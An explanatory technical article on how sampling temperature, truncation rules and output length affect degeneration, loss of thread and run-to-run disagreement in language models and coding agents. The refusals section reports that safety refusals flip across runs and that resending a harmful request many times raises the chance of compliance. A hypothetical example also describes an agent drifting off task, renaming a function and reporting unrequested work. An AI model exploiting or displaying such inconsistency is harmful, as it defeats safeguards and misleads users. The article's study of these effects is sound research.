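# How sampling settings and sequence length affect incoherence in language-model outputs and actions

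## What are sampling settings, and what does "incoherence" mean?

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary that usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and separate software, called the sampler, uses those scores to pick one. Sampling settings are the numbers that control this choice. The best known is temperature, which affects how often the sampler picks a token other than the highest-scoring one.

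Sampling settings mattered less when the output was a paragraph for a person to read. AI agents now use language models to carry out tasks through tools such as a command line, and the model picks many thousands of tokens in sequence before anyone looks at the result. People tend to call failures over such long sequences "incoherence", but the word refers to at least three different things, and a test for one can miss the others entirely.

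### From scores to a draw

Machine-learning researchers call the scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(l_i/T)$.

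Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0. At $T = 1$, their weights are $e^4 \approx 54.6$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^0 = 1$. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 63, gives the probabilities in the middle row below.

| Temperature | Token with logit 4 | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

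Temperature rescales the gaps between logits, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(l_i - l_j)/T}$. The leading token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up at $T = 0.5$, 7 times at $T = 1$ and under 3 times at $T = 2$. The ranking never changes, but the least likely token gains the most in relative terms, going from a probability of about 0.0003 at $T = 0.5$ to 0.09 at $T = 2$. This hardly matters with three tokens, but a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens that the model considers very unlikely, and together they can make up a large share of the sampled tokens at higher temperatures.

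Sampling happens after the neural network has computed its logits. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress that this computation is deterministic under controlled conditions. The same input text gives the same logits, and randomness enters only when the sampler draws a token.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. Sampling from the softmax approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches 0. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software generally treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding.

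Truncation rules fall between greedy decoding and sampling from the whole vocabulary. Each rule discards unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. The sampler then draws from the remaining tokens, called the candidate set.

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, however likely or unlikely they are. With k = 2 and $T = 1$, the sampler in the example draws between the first two tokens at 0.88 and 0.12.
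- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking and keeps the shortest list of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and $T = 1$ it keeps two tokens, because the first alone reaches only 0.87.
- Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. A fraction of 0.1 puts the bar at 0.087 in the example at $T = 1$, and again two tokens pass.
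- Top-nσ, a proposal by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, works on the logits directly. It keeps the tokens whose logit lies within n standard deviations of the highest one. The logits 4, 2 and 0 have a standard deviation of 1.63, so n = 1 keeps only the first token.

The order in which temperature and truncation are applied also matters. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used packages for running models, apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. With temperature first, the candidate sets of top-p and min-p grow as the temperature rises. Top-k keeps the same number of tokens by definition. Tang and colleagues prove that top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing all logits by $T$ scales the distance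 to the top logit and the standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels out of the condition.

### From one draw to a whole run

After each draw, the sampler appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer text. Every token therefore becomes input to all later draws, so a poor token drawn by chance keeps affecting which tokens are likely to come next. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different 20-token continuations.

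Many current models also have a thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the recommended settings in this mode combine temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. The chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the model generates it with the same draw-and-append loop as any other text. A single different draw early in the chain can lead two attempts at a problem to reason along quite different lines, so such a difference does not show that the network explored several lines at random and chose among them.

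Agents put a second loop around the first. A controlling program gives the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, such as a shell command or a database query. The program executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A step is one unit of this work, such as a tool call or a calculation, and a run is a complete attempt at the task, from the prompt to the final answer or last action. The coding agents that Roush and colleagues tested issue tens to a few hundred commands and edits in a run, and the text the model reads at each step grows to tens of thousands of tokens.

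Sampling a different token often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. In one run, the model writes a call to look up the order. In another run, identical up to that point, it samples the first token of a call that escalates the case to a human. The two runs then contain different tool results and increasingly diverge. Similarly, a database query might select "active" accounts in one run and "active or pending" accounts in another, a small difference in text that could have large consequences.

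### Three things that people call incoherence

Degeneration is a failure of the text itself, which turns into word salad or repeats itself in a loop. Roush and colleagues saw both when they forced open-weight models to keep writing for 16,000 tokens. At temperature 2 with top-p, the stories were word salad from the first paragraph. At temperature 1, the models mostly ended up looping, as they did under greedy decoding. Detecting a loop requires no knowledge of the task. The team counted a text as looping if, from some point onwards, at least 80% of the remaining 1,000-token windows repeated 32-token sequences at least half the time.

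Loss of thread means that a model departs, within one run, from the task, facts or plan it started with. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a date-parsing function but keep the function's name, because other programs depend on it. Forty steps in, an unrelated test fails. The agent switches to working on that test, renames the function in the process, and ends by summarizing work the user didn't ask for. Because every command was valid and every sentence reads well, the fault is visible only when someone compares the end of the run with its beginning.

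Disagreement between runs shows up only when several attempts are compared. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked the same model each question from an AI safety set 30 times. On one question, about disconnection, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently with nearly every sample. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from its average behaviour. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors in every run, to 1, when all its errors are inconsistent. Because error-incoherence is a share, a model that rarely errs can still score high.

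Each of these can occur without the others. A model under greedy decoding may fall into a loop, and on a perfectly repeatable machine it would repeat that loop in every run, which is degeneration without disagreement. An agent that forgets the same instruction at the same point in every run loses track of its task consistently. Thirty runs may each follow a sensible plan from start to finish in good prose, yet arrive at several different answers.

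An output can also be incoherent in the everyday sense but have no error-incoherence because of how the latter is measured. On coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues compute error-incoherence from which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) pass after each run. An agent at a very high temperature might produce garbage commands in all 30 runs. The garbage would differ from run to run, but the code would stay unrepaired and the same tests would fail each time. Because the test results don't vary, the formula would count the whole error as consistent. The agent's error-incoherence would be zero, even though its commands were extremely incoherent in the everyday sense.

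An agent can also be called coherent in a more ambitious sense, if its behaviour fits the pursuit of a single goal. Hägele and colleagues include an earlier survey in which people ranked 60 entities, among them AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions, by how well a single goal could explain each one's behaviour. Counting disagreements between runs may be relevant to such judgements about goals, but it does not measure this kind of coherence directly.

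### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Runs of a served model, one that runs on a server for many users at once, often disagree at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store a model's intermediate results as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to the much larger number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The same additions in the same order always give the same result, so rounding leads to different results only when something changes the order.

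In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post of September 2025, Horace He argued that the same prompt can produce different outputs because servers process requests in batches. He argued that a popular explanation, that parallel hardware finishes thousands of calculations in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same bits each time, and when a model generates text, no operation in the standard calculation depends on which core finishes first. However, the server's low-level routines split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The user can neither see nor control this, so the same prompt can produce logits that differ in the last digits. Usually this changes nothing. But when two tokens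 are almost tied for first place, the difference can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes, and every later token then builds on a different text.

He's test used a large Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, temperature 0 and the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". A thousand completions of 1,000 tokens each contained 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". All 1,000 completions were identical when the model ran with replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards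 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the same work.

The 80 distinct texts may differ little in meaning, since one changed word makes a text distinct and Queens is part of New York City. A later check found much less divergence. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B under greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight identical prompts gave a different text, starting at token 58. Because the test used a single prompt, it shows that batching can change the output but not how often it does.

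*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. But the variation almost disappeared in a 32-bit format, which points to rounding as the cause. Reasoning models varied more than others, plausibly because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

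Repeatability is a separate matter from temperature. In a demonstration by Hydari and Iqbal, two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample at temperature 0.8 on an ordinary processor and should produce identical text because they use the same seed for their pseudo-random numbers. But an agent at temperature 0 can act differently from one run to the next, even on a deterministic server, because a web page has changed or a database query has timed out.

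## Does temperature matter at ordinary settings, between 0 and 1?

In most experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 has little effect on average accuracy (the share of all attempts that succeed), though in some cases accuracy rises or falls a lot. It usually reduces agreement between runs, meaning how often repeated attempts at the same task end the same way.

### How accuracy can stay level while reliability drops

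Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, five times each. The table shows three ways in which it could succeed in 60% of its attempts.

| Chance of success on each task | Average accuracy | All five runs succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on six tasks, 0 on four | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 on six tasks, 0.3 on four | 60% | 20% | 93% |
| 0.6 on all ten | 60% | 8% | 99% |

These agents have the same average, but the first is three times as reliable as the second for a company that needs the same refund request handled correctly every time.

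If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then $k$ independent runs all succeed with probability $p_i^k$. Researchers call the average of this over all tasks pass^k, and they call the chance of at least one success pass@k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate pass^k from $m$ runs per task, $c_i$ of them successful, as

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

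where $N$ is the number of tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no failure. It is a strict measure: a task that an agent solves in nine of ten runs adds only 0.5 to the sum for pass^5, because half of all sets of five include the failed run.

Real agents fall between the rows of the table. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, cites a result from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. If GPT-4o had had a 60% chance of solving each task in each run, it would have solved under 2% of them in all eight, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

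On a perfectly repeatable machine, greedy decoding would put every agent in the first row. Raising the temperature can then make guaranteed successes only probable and turn guaranteed failures into occasional successes, and these changes may cancel out in the average.

### Accuracy on single answers

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a 100-question multiple-choice exam at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with ten attempts per question. No model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. GPT-3.5's accuracy also didn't change significantly on a 1,000-question exam (p = 0.40). These results don't rule out a small effect, and most of the models did get slightly worse as the temperature rose.

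When Renze and Guven split the long exam by subject, two of the ten parts showed a significant difference: analytic reasoning for law-school applicants and SAT mathematics. The cause was the same redistribution as in the table above. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none. From 0.1 upwards, its results on individual questions became more mixed, but its average over all questions stayed about the same. For every model, the wording of the answers also varied more as the temperature rose. Renze and Guven recommended temperature 0 for problem-solving because it made results more reproducible without lowering accuracy and stayed well away from the range above 1, where GPT-3.5's accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

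Much newer models show the same flat accuracy when they recall facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked about facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer counted as complete recall only if it gave every verified account and nothing wrong. They ran four open-weight models on all 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with every other setting fixed. Complete recall differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between the two temperatures. It was higher at temperature 0 for one model and lower for the other three, and the ranking of the models didn't change. These are net changes, which would be the same if a few questions or a hundred had switched in each direction, so they don't show how often the runs agreed on individual questions.

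Tasks that demand exact output seem to be more sensitive to temperature, at least for some models. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write simulation code for mechanical systems such as a Newton's cradle. The code had to run, connect the right components with the right parameters, and reproduce the motion in an expert's simulation almost exactly. They tested six models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.05, with 1,000 tasks in a standard run.

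The success rates of Google's two Gemma 4 models barely changed with temperature. The success rate of ministral-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral, fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1, far more than chance would explain with that many tasks. The other models' success rates also fell as temperature rose when they answered without reasoning. But gpt-oss:20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned at medium effort.

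Accuracy probably declines on such tasks because a simulation contains many numbers and one wrong number fails the whole task. An occasional unlucky draw therefore does more harm than it would in a three-sentence answer. The stability of the Gemma 4 models is harder to explain. Gerstmayr and colleagues attribute it partly to the models' design, since the recommended temperatures for them are high. One possible mechanism, which the experiment did not test, is that these models concentrate more of their probability on the leading token. If that token's logit is 10 above the runner-up's, it is about 22,000 times as likely as the runner-up at temperature 1, and sampling will pick the same token as greedy decoding almost every time.

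Studies that directly measure agreement between outputs tend to find a clearer effect of temperature than studies of accuracy. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which tests models on trust evaluation, ran its hardest task five times at each temperature and counted the questions whose five outputs were not all identical. Lower temperatures gave more consistent outputs, but accuracy had no clear relation to temperature across models.

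### Accuracy and agreement in agents

An agent draws many more tokens per run than a chatbot does per answer, so one might expect it to suffer more from a high temperature. The largest experiment doesn't bear this out. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix. They combined each model with two controlling programs and ran each combination ten times at the temperature that the model's developers suggest and ten times at 0, which came to 60,000 runs. With R2E-Gym, one of the two controlling programs, the average scores were:

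| Model | Suggested temperature | Score at suggested temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for use in coding agents, lost over 40% of its score under greedy decoding with one controlling program. With the other, its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2 scored about the same under greedy decoding as at its suggested temperature, but that temperature is only 0.2, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do at 1.

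Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. That may be right, but the scores alone don't rule out the possibility that greedy decoding did worse because it trapped the model in loops.

Temperature 0 also did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation between DeepSWE-preview's ten runs was 1.5 percentage points at both temperatures with R2E-Gym, and 1.0 at both with the other program. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B with the other program rose from 0.7 at temperature 0.6 to 1.2 at temperature 0, but I would not put much weight on that increase.

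 A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so chance could easily produce the difference.

Results on individual tasks can vary a lot even when the spread is only 1.5 points, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. If tasks vary independently, about 225 coin-flip tasks out of 500 would produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Greedy decoding on these servers therefore left the agents far from the first row of the example.

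At the suggested temperatures, the tasks solved varied widely from run to run. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, with the other controlling program and a temperature of only 0.2, solved 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% respectively.

Two smaller tests are consistent with these results. In one, Mehta ran agents built on four models at temperatures 0, 0.3 and 0.7, on questions whose answers require combining several documents. Accuracy moved by at most 2 percentage points, while the number of distinct action sequences rose with temperature. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 1.0 to 2.2 per question. With 20 questions and five runs each, 2 points is only two runs out of 100, so the test is too small to rule out a real effect of that size on accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, detecting a real 2-point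 gain takes about nine full runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point gain about 36, according to a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two unnamed models at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best around 0.85 and 1.0, and the other did best at 0.55. The second model was also less sensitive to temperature, possibly because its stricter top-p and top-k settings already removed most of the unlikely tokens.

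### Refusals

For safety, a model's average behaviour can matter less than its worst response. If a model complies with a dangerous request 5% of the time, a user who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often such decisions change. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label differed among the five runs at each temperature.

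| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Much of the increase, and nearly all of it for Qwen3 8B, comes between temperatures 0 and 0.3. The rate of full compliance did not rise with it, so here too the average did not track the agreement between runs. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because some responses were too muddled to help with the request.

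Some of the flips come from inconsistent labelling by the judge model, including at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 89% of responses. A change from refusal to partial compliance also counts as a flip. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agree. By that criterion, 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Responses seem to vary mostly when it's unclear whether a request is harmful at all.

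One response per request becomes less informative for an evaluator as the temperature rises. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. The experiment covered only small models and direct requests without adversarial wording.

### Why greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop

Temperature 0 is appealing if it gives the most agreement and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The main argument against it is that greedy decoding makes some models repeat themselves endlessly.

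Suppose a model has just repeated a passage, and its next token will either start the passage again, with probability 0.7, or move on, with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely token, so it repeats the passage forever. At temperature 1, the chance that the model is still in the loop after ten passes is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.845 and 0.155, and the chance rises to about 19%. Real loops are harder to leave, because the probability of repeating tends to grow with each pass.

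Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to this kind of degeneration in 2020 by showing that low-temperature sampling can produce generic, repetitive text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) write that the problem eased as models grew and their training data improved, then returned in severe form with reasoning models.

One study sampled 20 responses from open reasoning models to each problem from two years of the AIME competition, at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping declined as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%, both trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.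 Looping was also more common on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small reasoning model, looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of a larger model, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. If it had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more than its teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues see errors in learning as a key cause. They describe two ways these errors produce loops.

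In the first, the right next move is hard to learn, and an easy but unproductive move, such as restating a known fact, is always available. Suppose the teacher makes the right move with probability 0.7 and restates a fact with probability 0.3, and that the right move is one of five, depending on context, but the student can't distinguish the contexts. The student can do no better than match the overall frequencies, so it gives each of the five moves a probability of 0.14 and the restatement 0.3. Greedy decoding makes progress with the teacher's probabilities, but with the student's it restates the fact every time. In general, if the easy move has probability $p$ and there are $n$ indistinguishable hard moves, each hard move gets $(1-p)/n$, so greedy decoding chooses the easy one whenever $p > (1-p)/n$.

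In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to sort letters into pairs and work out a probability. It began sensibly, then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement endlessly. Pipis and colleagues gave the text up to the start of the final loop to QwQ-32B, which continued it under greedy decoding and made substantial progress, so the text did not make every model loop.

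The other mechanism can occur even when no move is hard. When several moves are about equally good, small errors in the learned probabilities favor one of them, and favor the same one whenever a similar situation comes up. On another AIME problem, the model repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started over.

Raising the temperature helps with both mechanisms, because the sampler sometimes picks another move. But it doesn't change the learned probabilities, which is why Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. In the numerical example, a student sampling at temperature 1 would still make the right move only 14% of the time, compared with 70% for its teacher. Consistent with this, the small OpenThinker models wrote much longer responses than their teacher even at temperatures where they had largely stopped looping.

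How much loops matter depends on the task. *ToolFailBench* (2026) ran QwQ-32B on 1,000 tool-use tasks at temperature 0 and again at a higher temperature. The number of runs with degenerate repetition fell from 34 to 22, which could be partly chance, but the model's tool-use score hardly changed, going from 75.47% to 75.60%. Loops can still occur at temperature 1, as they did in the 16,000-token texts of Roush and colleagues, though having to keep writing is a harsher test than solving a problem and stopping.

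Another approach is to penalize repetition directly. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule that checks whether the latest tokens match an earlier passage. If they do, the rule lowers the logit of the token that came next in that passage by $\lambda\beta^{n-L}$, where $n$ is the length of the match and $L$ is the length allowed without penalty. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty doubles for each additional matching token. Ordinary repetition penalties instead lower the scores of all tokens that have appeared before, including line breaks and names that a text has to reuse.

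In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the rule reduced the share of tokens that extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that altered logits equally often, but regardless of matches, left the share at 12.1%, so the reduction came from the matching and not just from altering the logits. Loops were rarer in compressed versions of two much larger models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and the rule roughly halved them there too. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it caused no measurable loss on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Weidmann invented the rule, so an independent replication would be useful.

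### What developers recommend

Developers advise against greedy decoding for reasoning models partly because of loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI for the usual recommended temperature of 0.6 to 1, and gives as the other reason that models should explore alternative lines of reasoning. The settings Pan and colleagues list as recommended for recent open-weight models are in the same range.

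| Model family | Developer | Temperature | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, thinking mode | Alibaba | 1.0 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 1.0 | top-k 64, top-p 0.95 |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 0.6 | top-p 0.95 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 1.0 | none (top-p 1.0) |

Most of these recommendations pair a fairly high temperature with a truncation rule. Top-k 20 limits the sampler to the 20 most likely tokens, so temperature 1 is a milder setting for Qwen3.6 than for gpt-oss, which has no such limit. Renze and Guven's advice to use temperature 0 predates the widespread use of reasoning models and doesn't suit many of them. In their main tests, Gerstmayr and colleagues used temperature 0 for most models without reasoning and the default, usually around 1, for models with it.

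Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the sampler and can choose any temperature. With a closed model, users' programs send requests to the developer's servers through an API, and the developer decides whether to accept the requested temperature, impose a fixed one or ignore the request. Research papers report the requested temperature, which may not be the one used. Pan and colleagues list temperature 0 for the models they reached through an API, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Gerstmayr and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 at their default settings. Mehta also had to set top-p to 0.95 before Gemini 3 Pro would sample at random.

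Many users never change the temperature, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives 1.0 as the default for most providers. An agent with default settings is therefore likely to run at the top of the 0-to-1 range, where average accuracy is often about as high as at lower temperatures, but a single successful run is weaker evidence that the next one will succeed.

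## Why do long outputs and agents break down at high temperature?

Average accuracy stays flat until somewhere above temperature 1. Roush and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, with 1 to 122 billion parameters, on coding, mathematics, writing and reading tasks at temperatures up to 2 and sometimes 3. At temperature 2, coding agents that used top-p solved none of their tasks, while the same models with top-nσ solved about as many as at temperature 1. Since the temperature was the same, the difference must come from which tokens each truncation rule allowed the models to sample.

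### How unlikely tokens get into the draw

Suppose only one token makes sense at some point in a text, and the vocabulary holds 100,000 others, each with a logit 20 lower than that token's. These others are the tail, the many tokens the model gives very low probability. At temperature $T$, each has a weight of $e^{-20/T}$ relative to the sensible token, so their total weight is $100{,}000 \times e^{-20/T}$.

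| Temperature | Chance of drawing a tail token, without truncation | Tokens that top-p 0.9 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 1 |
| 1.3 | 2% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 14% | about 28,000 |
| 2 | 82% | about 88,000 |

Even at temperature 2, the sensible token is about 22,000 times as likely as any single tail token, but there are so many tail tokens that together they outweigh it. The sensible token reaches a 90% top-p threshold alone at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 it holds only 18% of the probability. Top-p sampling therefore also keeps about 88,000 tail tokens, and the chance of drawing nonsense falls only from 82% to 80%.

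Real models behave similarly. In a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, after the words "It had been launched over three hundred years ago", top-p 0.9 kept 4 tokens at temperature 1 and 51,845 at temperature 2. The next table gives the median number of tokens kept per draw when ten models wrote stories, and includes two newer rules, p-less and top-H. P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws give the same token. Top-H adds tokens from most to least likely until the entropy of the set, a measure of how uncertain the draw is, reaches 40% of the entropy of the whole vocabulary.

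| Truncation rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 |
| Top-k 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 54 |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The set of tokens that min-p keeps grows slowly with temperature because min-p compares each token's probability with the top token's. A token whose logit is $d$ below the highest passes min-p 0.1 if $e^{-d/T} \ge 0.1$, or $d \le T \ln 10 \approx 2.3\,T$. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the largest allowed $d$, so min-p 0.1 at temperature 2 keeps the same tokens as min-p 0.01 at temperature 1.

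For top-nσ, the temperature cancels. If the sampler divides all logits by $T$ first, token $i$ passes when

$$\frac{l_i}{T} \;\ge\; \max_j \frac{l_j}{T} - n\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{l}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\max_j l_j - n\,\sigma(l)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logits over the vocabulary. Multiplying both sides by $T$ leaves $l_i \ge \max_j l_j - n\,\sigma(l)$, which does not contain $T$. Temperature then only shifts probability among the tokens that passed. Top-k has a fixed set too, but Tang and colleagues object that a constant k can't tell sensible tokens from noise in different contexts. Where only one token makes sense, top-k 50 still admits 49 others.

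### From one bad token to a ruined run

If each draw has a chance $q$ of producing a tail token, the chance of at least one in $N$ draws is $1 - (1 - q)^N$. In the invented example, at temperature 1 and without truncation, this chance reaches 87% after 10,000 tokens. At temperature 1.3, it takes only 100 tokens. A short answer may therefore stay coherent at a temperature that would make a long one incoherent.

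A model can often continue coherently after one stray token, but the token stays in the text. Roush and colleagues think that each stray token pushes the model a little further from the kind of text it was trained on, until it can't recover. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits what degenerate outputs look like. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026), a study of short answers, one response from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.3 begins by explaining the gross profit method for valuing an inventory, loses coherence midway, and ends in a string of unrelated words and word fragments.

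### Coding agents

A stray token can do more harm in an agent's output than in a story, because a shell command with one wrong character may not run at all. Roush and colleagues gave agents issues from SWE-bench Verified and counted an issue as solved only if the agent's patch passed the repository's tests. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 issues, with at most 250 steps per run.

| Truncation rule | Solved at temperature 1 | Solved at 1.5 | Solved at 2 |
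|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Top-H 0.4 | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| P-less | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

At temperature 1, the choice of rule made no detectable difference. A second test used 100 new issues and compared rules chosen in advance on three Qwen3.5 models. At temperature 2, top-p and Top-H again solved none. Top-nσ solved 46 with the 9-billion-parameter model, 62 with the 27-billion one and 53 with the 35-billion one. Across six combinations of model and issue set at temperature 2, top-nσ solved 277 issues that top-p failed, and the reverse never happened.

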